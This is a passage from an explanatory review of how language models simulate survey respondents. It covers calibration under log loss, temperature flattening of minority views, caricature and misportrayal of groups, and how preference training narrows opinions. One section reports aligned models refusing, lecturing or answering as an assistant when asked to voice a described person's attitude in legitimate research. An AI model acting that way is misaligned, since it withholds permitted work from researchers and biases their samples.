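Now compare any set of probabilities q with the true shares p:

L(q) − L(p) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 0

The inequality holds because ln x is never smaller than 1 − 1/x, and the result is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution. Every other distribution has a higher loss, because ln x equals 1 − 1/x only when x is 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score with this property strictly proper.

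If a group splits 80, 15 and 5 percent among three answers, a model that predicts this distribution has an average loss of 0.61. A model that underestimates the minority answers, predicting 96.2, 3.4 and 0.4 percent, has an average loss of 0.82. A model that gave the majority's answer with complete certainty would have infinite loss as soon as one dissenter's answer appeared in the text.

Experiments with base models fit this theory. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether models are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Nearly all the base models were calibrated, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. Preference training, which doesn't use a proper loss, made one model's calibration much worse. These tests used questions with correct answers, so they don't show that base models reproduce the spread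 of opinion in a population. But they are evidence against the idea that log loss by itself pushes probabilities towards the most common answer. Li and colleagues' results can't settle whether log loss has this effect, because all their models had been post-trained.

### Where the narrowing comes from

Log loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of opinions in its training text, which can differ greatly from the distribution among people. Small groups write little of that text, so errors about them hardly affect the total loss. Suppose a group accounts for one in every 100,000 opinions in the text, and its views split 80/15/5. If the model predicts a split of 96.2/3.4/0.4 instead, its average loss rises by only about 0.000002. Training then does little to correct the error, and the simulated answers may rest mostly on what larger groups write. *Large Language Models Portray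 Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) reports a pattern consistent with this, although prejudice in the training text could also produce it.

Text also seldom identifies its author. A persona prompt names certain traits, so the model has to rely on text that mentions them, and people may mention a trait mainly when it fits what they are saying. Suppose the members of a church that opposes abortion are evenly split on the issue. Members who agree with the church mention their faith in 20% of their posts on the subject, and those who disagree do so in 5%. If each side writes 500 posts, 100 posts mention faith and oppose abortion, and 25 mention faith and support it. The even split has become 80 to 20 in the text that a model can link to the church, and a model with the lowest possible log loss would reproduce that ratio.

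Another cause is that persona prompts usually leave out most of what divides a group. Suppose 1,000 people fit the same short description but split 80/15/5 among three answers. Randomly sampling 1,000 answers from a model with accurate probabilities would roughly reproduce that split. But if the researcher records only the most likely answer for each persona, as Argyle and colleagues did with votes, all 1,000 personas get the majority answer.

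A model may also ignore the traits that the prompt does name. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 answer as 100 people from the World Values Survey, based on traits such as sex, education, religion and decade of birth. One man, born in the 1970s and with a middle level of education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The simulated answer was "strongly disagree", with the explanation that he would value education equally for both. The team also had the models write claims that people with each trait might make about a question. On half of the questions, all the claims took the same side, regardless of the trait.

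Models can often describe disagreement that their simulated people don't express, so missing information doesn't fully explain why minority views disappear. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer, and also read off the probabilities each model assigned to the answers. Entropy, which is higher the more evenly answers are spread, averaged 0.77 for real people. The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

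This suggests that the models contain information about minorities that ordinary persona prompting doesn't bring out, but the stated percentages may be partly a generic guess. When Liu and colleagues asked one model for percentages without naming a country, the result matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than opinion in all but one of 66 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, and the result matched because opinion in Mongolia was almost evenly spread. The prompts may also have contributed to the concentration, because in the main experiments the team asked for the answer of a typical member of the group, which is the most common answer.

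### Temperature and the missing dissenters

The way the software picks answers can remove minority views even when a model's probabilities are accurate. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, this changes nothing. At 0.5, the power is 2, so the software squares each probability before rescaling. In a group of 1,000 people who split 80/15/5, the squares sum to 0.665, and the result is as follows:

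| Answer | True share | Share squared | Share after rescaling | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.6400 | 96.2% | 800 | 962 |
| B | 15% | 0.0225 | 3.4% | 150 | 34 |
| C | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.4% | 50 | 4 |

The 50 people who give answer C become about 4. The 50 would become about 17 at a temperature of 0.7, which Yu and colleagues used because it is so common. All 50 would disappear at a temperature of zero, which gave Peng and colleagues their best correlation with individual people.

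But low temperature can't be the only cause of flattening. Bisbee and colleagues got their narrow spread at a temperature of 1, where the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower settings narrowed it further. Raising the temperature above 1 didn't solve the problem, because the model produced gibberish or answers in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4, and its responses were still less diverse in meaning than people's. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that the quality of generated text drops when entropy is too high or too low. A higher temperature affects every token, so it makes both unusual opinions and nonsensical words in the middle of a sentence more likely.

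Even without the gibberish, a higher temperature would not assign minority answers to the right people. Suppose it brings answer C back to 5%, but nothing in the prompts distinguishes the 50 people who really give that answer. The simulation then gives it to about 50 people at random, and on average only 2.5 of them (5% of 50) correspond to real dissenters. Even if the real dissenters are mostly young men who distrust the courts, the simulated ones will be a cross-section of the whole group. A researcher would get the correct percentage but learn nothing about who dissents or what else they believe.

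Yu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried another way to add variety. Before each model answered, they gave it a summary of the claims it had written for the various traits, including any contradictions. The answers became more varied, but the models still predicted what individuals had said only slightly better than chance. On questions about gender, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 40% to 30%.

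### Why fringe views go first

Lowering the temperature reduces rare views the most because it acts on the ratios between answers. A temperature of 0.5 squares those ratios, so if answer A starts out about 5 times as common as B and 16 times as common as C, it becomes 28 times as common as B and 256 times as common as C. B loses 77% of its supporters and C loses 92%. If 1% of a group dissents, the simulated share at the same temperature falls to about one in 10,000, and a sample of 1,000 simulated members has a 90% chance of containing no dissenters. Fringe views are also the most affected by the shortage of text, since few people write in support of them.

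Flattening removes a view because it is rare, whether or not it is extreme. Wu and colleagues describe a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 often chose the numbers most popular with people (33, 50 and 66), but it chose other numbers, including moderate ones, much less often than people did. An extreme view survives flattening if it is the group's most common answer, and the simulation then also attributes it to members who hold milder views.

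In studies of polarisation, this loss of variation can make two groups look further apart than they are, even if the simulation gets both averages right. Suppose Democrats and Republicans differ by 20 points in their average rating of some group, and ratings within each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. The two curves overlap by about 69%. If the simulation cuts the standard deviation to 10, the overlap falls to 32%. The simulation has then lost many of the people whose feelings resemble those of the other party, who are the people a researcher looking for common ground would most want to study.

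The averages can also be wrong. In Bisbee and colleagues' first simulation, run in April 2023, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was about 6.5 times as large as in the survey. Later runs gave inconsistent results, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain.

Flattening can also make a simulation miss a small movement that later grows. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone, the person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and so on until all 100 have joined. If a simulation gives everyone a threshold close to the average of about 50, nobody starts the protest. In their review, Wu and colleagues identified nine studies of questions that depend heavily on differences between people,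 such as how markets move or opinions polarise. Researchers had checked both the average and the spread of the simulated behaviour in only four of the nine.

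## When does a simulated group become a caricature?

A caricature is a simulation that exaggerates what is thought to set a group apart from everyone else, in its members' opinions or the way they talk. This differs from flattening, which understates how much the members differ from one another. A related error is misportrayal, in which a simulation resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say. For example, a simulated blind man is a caricature if he brings up his blindness in response to every question. If he also describes it the way sighted people imagine it, the simulation misportrays blind people.

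### Measuring exaggeration in a text

Researchers can look for caricature in multiple-choice answers by comparing percentages, but free text has none. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a measure for text with two parts, individuation and exaggeration.

Individuation is how easily a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts, can tell the persona's text from a default person's. The team had GPT-4 write 100 online posts on a topic as a member of some group and 100 as "a person". They trained the classifier on 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% would mean the persona made no recognisable difference. High accuracy isn't an error in itself, because real groups often write differently.

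Exaggeration is how far the text stresses the persona over the topic. To measure it, the team also had GPT-4 write posts as the persona with no topic. The words that distinguish these posts from a default person's posts on the topic define an axis, with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. Each set of posts has an average position on this axis, and the score is:

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

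Here s is the position of the persona's posts on the topic, t is the position of the default person's posts on the topic, and p is the position of the persona's posts with no topic. If t is 0.1, p is 0.6 and s is 0.3, the score is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the persona's posts keep to the topic as closely as the default person's do, and a score of 1 means they are as much about the persona as posts with no topic.

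The team tested 14 groups defined by race or ethnicity, gender, politics or age. The classifier identified every group with better-than-chance accuracy. In a simulated online forum, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. In simulated interviews, the five most exaggerated groups were the same, except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people.

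Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and education produced the most exaggeration, and the scores fell as the topics became more specific. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a non-binary person, the posts were mostly about identity, while the default person's posts were about the topic. When the topic is broad, the persona is probably the most specific part of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use specific topics.

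The measure doesn't use any text from real people, so it can't show whether real members of a group also bring up their identity when they discuss a topic. It also misses some stereotypes. One simulated woman, given no topic, praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning easier, yet the scores for women were low.

### Members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues did collect text from real people. For each of 16 American identities, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, making 3,200 participants in all. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. In July and August 2023, the team had four models answer the same questions 100 times as each identity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small model trained on data from which its developer had removed moralising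 answers.

The team used six measures of similarity, such as the distance from each simulated answer to the closest human one. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each question. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

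Two questions on political issues gave 48 comparisons for each group. The simulated answers were closer to the outsiders' answers in 32 of them for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it once mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The team found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase a complaint more positively, because the identity hardly affected those answers.

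Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom remark on their own race, but other people may. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The result for White people also shows that misportrayal and exaggeration are separate errors, since among racial and ethnic groups in *CoMPosT*, the highest exaggeration scores were for Black, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern people. Simulations of non-binary people scored badly on both misportrayal and exaggeration.

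Some participants seem to have used a chatbot to write their answers, which is a weakness of the study. One of the researchers read a sample of the human answers and judged that a language model had probably written 6 of the 100 outsiders' answers about life as a non-binary person, but 2 of the members'. For women, the figures were 8 and 0. A few such answers could make the models look more like the outsiders, especially on measures based on the closest human answer. The researchers didn't remove these answers because they found no reliable way to identify them.

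The same study measured flattening in four ways:

- the share of words and two-word phrases in an answer that few other answers contain;
- the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers;
- the total spread of the answers' meanings;
- the number of points on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal, that the answers cover.

The simulated answers varied less than real group members' answers for nearly every model, identity and measure. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. When simulating non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another described disputes over who counts as non-binary.

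### Names and other partial remedies

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the identity label with a name that suggests it, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". Writing appears alongside its author's name more often than alongside a label for the author's group, so a name may lead the model towards text written by members of that group. Names usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members, with exceptions such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. They helped less for White people. Names don't reveal disability or non-binary identity, so they can't improve simulations of people with impaired vision or non-binary people, who were among the most misportrayed.

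Some researchers add identities to a prompt just to get more varied answers, for instance when looking for problems with a new product. For this use, the team compared demographic labels with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short random descriptions, such as a person who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice. On every model, at least one of the alternatives produced at least as much variety as demographic labels. The random descriptions did best on three of the four models, although their scores on one measure were higher partly because details such as the cat turned up in the answers.

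Avoiding demographic labels also avoids some of the stereotypes that come with them. When asked to respond as a Black woman, GPT-4 produced openings such as "Hey girl!", and as a White man, "Hey buddy". But this remedy doesn't help with research on subpopulations, because a pollster who wants to know what Black women think can't substitute a group defined by something else, such as cat ownership.

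### What misrepresentation does to a group

Wang and colleagues argue that misportrayal repeats an old practice of speaking for others. Parents and carers have often spoken for autistic people, and have sought medical treatment when many autistic people wanted less stigma and better accommodation. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to study blindness, although someone who has just put on a blindfold doesn't get around the way an experienced blind person does. In both cases, people who lacked the experience defined what the group needed. A simulation based on outsiders' text could do the same, and its users might think they had consulted the group.

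Flattening can do a different kind of harm by hiding group members whose situation is unusual. If all simulated women give similar answers, the simulation leaves out experiences that Black women have and White women do not. Labels can also make differences between groups look natural and fixed, which Wang and colleagues call essentialising.

These harms depend on how inaccurate the simulation is, but part of the argument would apply even to an accurate one. Wang and colleagues cite the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who warns that once predictions are easy to make, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. A council that could predict disabled residents' views perfectly would still be deciding without them, and the residents would have no chance to persuade the council or to change their own minds.

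Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified in a pilot for a study with real participants, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the material would distress participants. They also see less harm in labelling large datasets, where they found little misportrayal, and in adding variety to a set of ideas. They object most to simulating answers about what it is like to belong to a group, because members have unique authority on that question.

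Simulated research can also harm groups that it doesn't simulate. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether models could replace participants in studies of stereotypes. They compared answers from 193 people and five open models about 50 groups defined by combinations of traits. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups more positively. A researcher who relied on such answers would overestimate the prejudice against these women, and might present that overestimate as public opinion.

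### People who don't fit their group

A caricature of a group leaves out people who disagree with their own side. An incongruous persona, such as a liberal who wants to increase military spending, has traits that seldom go together. Such people are common. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) analysed a Pew survey and found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

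Liu and colleagues tested whether models can write as such people. Each persona combined one of six labels (liberal, conservative, Black, White, man or woman) with a position on an issue. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's position or the opposite one, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the persona's position.

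| Type of persona | Typical combination | Incongruous combination | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 |

The average difference is 9.7 percentage points. The task was easy, since the prompt stated the position and the model only had to argue for it. Even so, about a quarter of the statements for political personas, the hardest case, took the opposite side. Liu and colleagues suggest the label pulls the model towards the view most people with that label hold. In a normal silicon sample, the persona prompt doesn't state the answer, so nothing counteracts this pull.

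When the models did take the unusual position, their statements exaggerated the group less, with an average score of 0.114 compared with 0.146 for typical combinations. But the statements were also slightly less varied. An unusual opinion in the prompt can therefore make a persona less stereotyped, if the model adopts it.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in three newer small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models received backstories based on Pew respondents, many of whom held views unusual for people like them, and had to predict the respondents' answers. With a prompt alone, the models were right 27–29% of the time. On politics, all three scored exactly 13.8%, which suggests each gave the same answer for everyone. A new training method raised overall accuracy to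 only 38–41%.

The new method didn't remove caricature either. Chu and colleagues tested it on a set of more stereotypical personas written for chatbots. Compared with ordinary further training, it made the personas easier to tell apart (an individuation score of 0.989 versus 0.931) but also more exaggerated (an exaggeration score of 0.862 versus 0.725).

### How losing dissenters widens the gap between groups

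Ignoring people whose answers are atypical of their group both flattens the group and exaggerates it. Suppose a country consists of two groups of equal size, and 65% of group A and 45% of group B would answer yes to a question. If a simulation answers yes for 30 of every 35 people in group A who would say no, and no for 30 of every 45 people in group B who would say yes, the simulated shares answering yes are 95% and 15%.

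The overall share is still 55%, and the variance, a measure of how much answers differ, doesn't reveal the error either. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of a group's answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share answering yes. For two groups of equal size, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the variances within the groups + average of (group share − overall share)²

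| | Group A | Group B | Overall | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 65% | 45% | 55% | 0.2375 | 0.0100 | 0.2475 |
| Simulation | 95% | 15% | 55% | 0.0875 | 0.1600 | 0.2475 |

Group membership accounts for 4% of the variance among the real people and 65% in the simulation. The total variance is the same in both, because for a yes-or-no question it depends only on the overall share who answer yes (0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475). If a simulation gets that share right, any variance it removes within groups is added between them.

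In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this by having two Claude and two Llama models answer questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, then calculating how much of the variance in answers each trait explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. When the models estimated the probability of each answer, their overall results for Americans nearly matched the real ones, but the exaggeration remained.

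Some of the excess comes from the method. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, and seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variance among 100 people by chance. That could account for many of the smaller differences, but not for a rise from 10% to over 60%. In one version of the test, the prompt asked for a single prediction for each person, which tends to assign every member of a group the group's most common answer. But the exaggeration was just as common when the models gave probabilities. More capable models didn't exaggerate less either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

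Simulated groups can also be too similar. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality? (2026)* found that persona prompts often produced very similar answers for groups that differ substantially in reality. This can happen when the simulation gets the overall result wrong. If 97% of both simulated groups answer yes, nearly all the disagreement within the groups is lost, along with all the difference between them.

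### Why a stronger push can make a simulation worse

A model that moves easily towards a group's views can also overshoot them. Suppose a dial sets how far a simulation moves groups A and B from the overall share of 55%. At 0, both groups stay at 55%. At 1, they reach their true shares of 65% and 45%, and at 4 they reach 95% and 15%. A model whose dial goes up to 4 has a wider reachable range than one whose dial stops at 1, but it simulates these groups most accurately at 1.

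| Dial setting | Group A | Group B | Error for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 10 points |
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 0 points |
| 2 | 75% | 35% | 10 points |
| 4 | 95% | 15% | 30 points |

A simulation that doubles the real gap between groups is therefore no more accurate than one that ignores the groups, and a larger exaggeration is worse. The variance between groups grows with the square of the dial setting. If the total variance stays the same, a rise in the between-group share from 10% to 60%, as on gender roles, makes the gaps about 2.4 times too wide (the square root of 6). This may help explain why Ratto found the survey's overall average more accurate than the models' answers for each group.

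Researchers can exaggerate a group's views without meaning to by adding true information to a persona. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from the 2020 ANES. They described each respondent as loving any party, politician or organisation the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100, and hating any rated 10 or less. These descriptions made the gap between the personas' feelings towards their own party and the other one 15 points wider than among the respondents. The gap matched the survey when the team left the descriptions out, but became too small when they also removed the respondent's party and vote.

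The setting that fixed this gap didn't fix everything. With the full description, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing the personas' loves and hates hardly changed this, and the judgements softened only when the party label was removed too. On a simulated social network, the full personas followed almost nobody from the other party, whereas 21.5% of the connections among American legislators on Twitter crossed party lines. No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures the team checked.

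Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is a difference between surveys and prompts. A survey records a person's position even on topics they seldom think about, but a persona prompt turns each position into an instruction that always applies. Someone who dislikes the other party but spends most evenings talking about gardening becomes a persona who expresses that dislike in every conversation. Adding a non-political interest doesn't solve this. Political polarisation stayed the same when the team made half the personas love soccer and the other half hate it.

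Steering a model on one trait can also change others. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents (2025)* found that models simulating political users on social media exaggerated the users' most noticeable traits, more for some political profiles than others. It also warns that making simulated users more faithful to a political leaning may make their language more toxic. A researcher who steers a model towards the far end of a political scale may get simulated people who are much more abusive than real people with those views, and could wrongly conclude that people who hold those views tend to be abusive.

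## Does training a model to be a good assistant put some opinions out of its reach?

Post-training can make an opinion so unlikely that a simulated sample never contains it, though it doesn't usually erase the opinion from the model. The model may refuse to answer as a person with that opinion, or replace the opinion with one that more people approve of. Or it may give its most likely answer nearly every time, so that less common opinions disappear even if nobody objects to them. Low temperature and short persona prompts can also reduce the variety of opinions, so the best evidence of post-training's effect comes from comparing a base model with the aligned model its developer made from it.

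### How preference training changes the odds of an answer

Preference training usually has two aims. The model should produce answers with a high reward, which is the score that a second model predicts human raters would give. It should also stay close to the base model, because training on reward alone tends to produce odd text that scores well and reads badly. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x in the base model, q(x) its probability in the trained model, and r(x) its reward. Training looks for the q that maximises:

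Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and β sets how much that distance counts. To find the maximum, define:

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r(x) and substituting the result into the first expression gives:

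β ln Z − β Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/q*(x))

The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, by the same inequality as for log loss. The optimal policy, the best possible result of training, is therefore proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β). *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses this formula to explain why aligned models underestimate behaviour that raters wouldn't endorse.

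Suppose 5% of a group hold some view, and the base model expresses it at the same rate. If answers expressing that view earn a reward 3β lower than the other answers, training multiplies the view's odds by e⁻³, about 0.05. Its share falls to about 0.26%, so two or three of every 1,000 simulated members express it instead of 50. If developers halve β and keep the rewards the same, the share falls to about one in 7,700.

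The same penalty has the following effect on views that start out more common:

| Share in the base model | Share after training |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 95% | 49% |

Lowering the temperature removes views because they are rare, but this penalty can reduce even a majority view to a small minority. No view's share falls to zero, because exp(reward/β) is always positive. A prompt that raised the view's base probability to 95% would bring it back to about half of the answers.

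The reward can also depend on the prompt. If raters reward accurate role-play, a hateful answer may score well when the prompt describes a hateful person. If they mark down hateful answers regardless of the prompt, a persona prompt has to overcome the full penalty to produce one.

An answer can also become rare without anyone disliking it. Suppose raters find both answers to a question acceptable, but 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. Developers normally fit the reward model so that the difference between the two rewards is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the base model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that calls this tendency preference collapse.

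The formula describes the ideal outcome of one stage of training, and real training may not reach it. It also leaves out the stage in which developers train the model on examples of good responses, including refusals.

### Refusals and lectures

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of base and aligned models as simulated respondents. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind the original GPT-3 studies, argues that what counts as helpful or harmful depends on the task. An assistant that repeats prejudice and misinformation can do harm on a huge scale, but a social scientist who studies prejudiced or misinformed people needs a model that accurately reproduces how those people think.

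Lyman and colleagues tested the base and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. In the first study, each prompt described a person by one trait, such as race, religion or sexuality, and specified whether the person liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group. The model then completed the person's opinion of that group. As a harmless comparison, some prompts described people only by their favourite colour. Each model completed 450 prompts, and GPT-4o classified the responses.

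Base models refused about 2% of the time, and aligned models up to ten times as often. Given the same prompt, about 40% of aligned models' responses contained moral commentary, compared with about 1% of base models' responses. One aligned model, for example, praised the user for appreciating Asian people and then warned against generalising about them. Many responses were also written in the voice of an AI assistant instead of the person described. Telling the models not to editorialise or respond as an assistant reduced such comments to almost a quarter of responses, but the models refused more often when instructions were added.

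How often the aligned models withheld an opinion wasn't closely related to how sensitive the subject was. They were much less likely than base models to give an opinion about people with a certain favourite colour, but almost as likely to give one about Republicans or Democrats.

Refusals also depend heavily on the form of the task. In their second study, Lyman and colleagues had the same models list four words that describe each party's supporters, and fewer than 0.1% of responses were refusals. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found refusal rates as low as 1–2% when earlier models answered multiple-choice survey questions on political and social topics, even though developers had encouraged the models not to take sides on contentious issues.

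Leaving refusals out of the results can bias a sample. Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated people dislike some group, and the model refuses to answer for 60% of them but for only 5% of the others. That leaves 80 answers expressing dislike and 760 that don't, so the estimated share of people who dislike the group is 9.5% instead of 20%. A researcher can at least count refusals and see that something is wrong, but it is much harder to notice when a model gives a valid answer that the real person would not have given.

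### Drift towards approved answers

Lyman and colleagues also measured this kind of error, using the strictest instructions for the aligned models. The base models' responses matched the attitude stated in the prompt nearly 80% of the time, about 20 points more often than the aligned models' responses. Most of the difference came from the third of prompts that stated a dislike. About a third of the base models' responses were negative, compared with only 9% of the aligned models', so the aligned models expressed a stated dislike at most 27% of the time. They did about as well as the base models when the person liked the group, and slightly better when the person was neutral.

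These prompts stated the person's attitude outright, so the aligned models' failure to express it wasn't due to missing information. For this kind of prompt, post-training made one end of the scale harder to reach. But the study had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the base models' hostile responses resembled what hostile people say.

The second study, which did have human answers for comparison, repeated the party-description task from the GPT-3 studies with personas based on 1,322 Americans. The base models' word lists were more negative than people's, and post-training made them more positive than people's. The aligned models' lists were also less extreme than the base models', which moved them further from the human ones. People used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, but it was much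 smaller in the aligned models' lists.

The aligned models did better on other measures. They mentioned social groups about as often as people did more closely than the base models. For all but one of them, GPT-4o's success at identifying the simulated writer's party was also closer to its success with real writers. They also followed instructions better. Five of the six base models kept writing after giving four words, for instance adding facts about the person, while four of the six aligned models stopped where they should. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better, and recommend testing several on the intended task.

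Survey researchers call it social desirability bias when answers drift towards what others approve of, as when people falsely tell an interviewer that they voted. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) looked for this bias in two sizes of Llama 3.1 and in GPT-4.1-mini. They used ten questions from the 2020 ANES and 5,441 simulated respondents per model. For nine of the questions, they identified the most socially approved answer, such as "increase" for a question about government spending to help people pay for health insurance.

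Chapala and colleagues then calculated a desirability gap, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the simulated answers lean further towards the approved side than the real ones. For questions without ordered answers, it is the difference between the shares of simulated and real people who choose the approved answer. For ordered scales, it is the difference between the average simulated and real answers, divided by the scale's length. The average gap was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. On gay marriage, though, the larger Llama model leaned the other way, expressing less support than the real respondents did.

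The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a general political slant could produce the same pattern. Left and right hardly differed on two of the questions, which allows a partial check. On the one about drug addiction, GPT-4.1-mini still had a gap of 0.30, which suggests that politics isn't the whole explanation. On the one about men's and women's roles, its gap was slightly negative.

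Chapala and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the wording of the prompt. Asking how "this respondent" would answer, instead of addressing the model as the respondent, reduced the average size of the gap from 0.31 to 0.25 for the smaller Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.16 for GPT-4.1-mini, but slightly increased it for the larger Llama model. Telling GPT-4.1-mini that nobody would judge its answers, as survey researchers do to encourage honesty in people, increased its gap by about a third. Chapala and colleagues didn't test base models, so they couldn't measure how much of the bias comes from post-training.

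Santurkar and colleagues compared base models with models trained on human feedback in 2023, when the main question was which people's views a model expresses without a persona. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and scored how closely the answers matched those of 60 American groups. The base models best matched people who were moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people.

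This resembles the make-up of the workers who rated responses for an earlier OpenAI study, many of whom were young and college-educated. It fits the formula, in which the result depends on whose approval sets the reward. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated the responses for the models it sold. Prompting the models to answer as a particular group improved most matches only modestly, and by about the same amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

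### Less variety, even on harmless questions

Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely language models' opinions match those of different groups. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.768 for very liberal people. Text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. The match worsened about twice as much for very conservative people, but it worsened for both groups, so a shift in political leaning can't fully explain the results.

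The cause was a loss of variety in the answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 assigned a probability above 99% to a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, which is more uniform than any real group of liberals. But the developer published few details about the two models, so they may differ in more than preference training.

Yu and colleagues also blame preference training for the one-sided claims in their study, where all personas supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places. But they tested only aligned models, so something else could be the cause.

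*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested more closely matched models on questions that few raters would have strong feelings about. It compared five pairs of small open models, each with one model that had preference training and a similar one that didn't. In four of the pairs, the model without preference training had still been trained to follow instructions, and its partner's preference training used AI-generated preferences. The two models in a pair generally started from the same base model, but one wasn't always built on the other, so some differences may come from other parts of their training.

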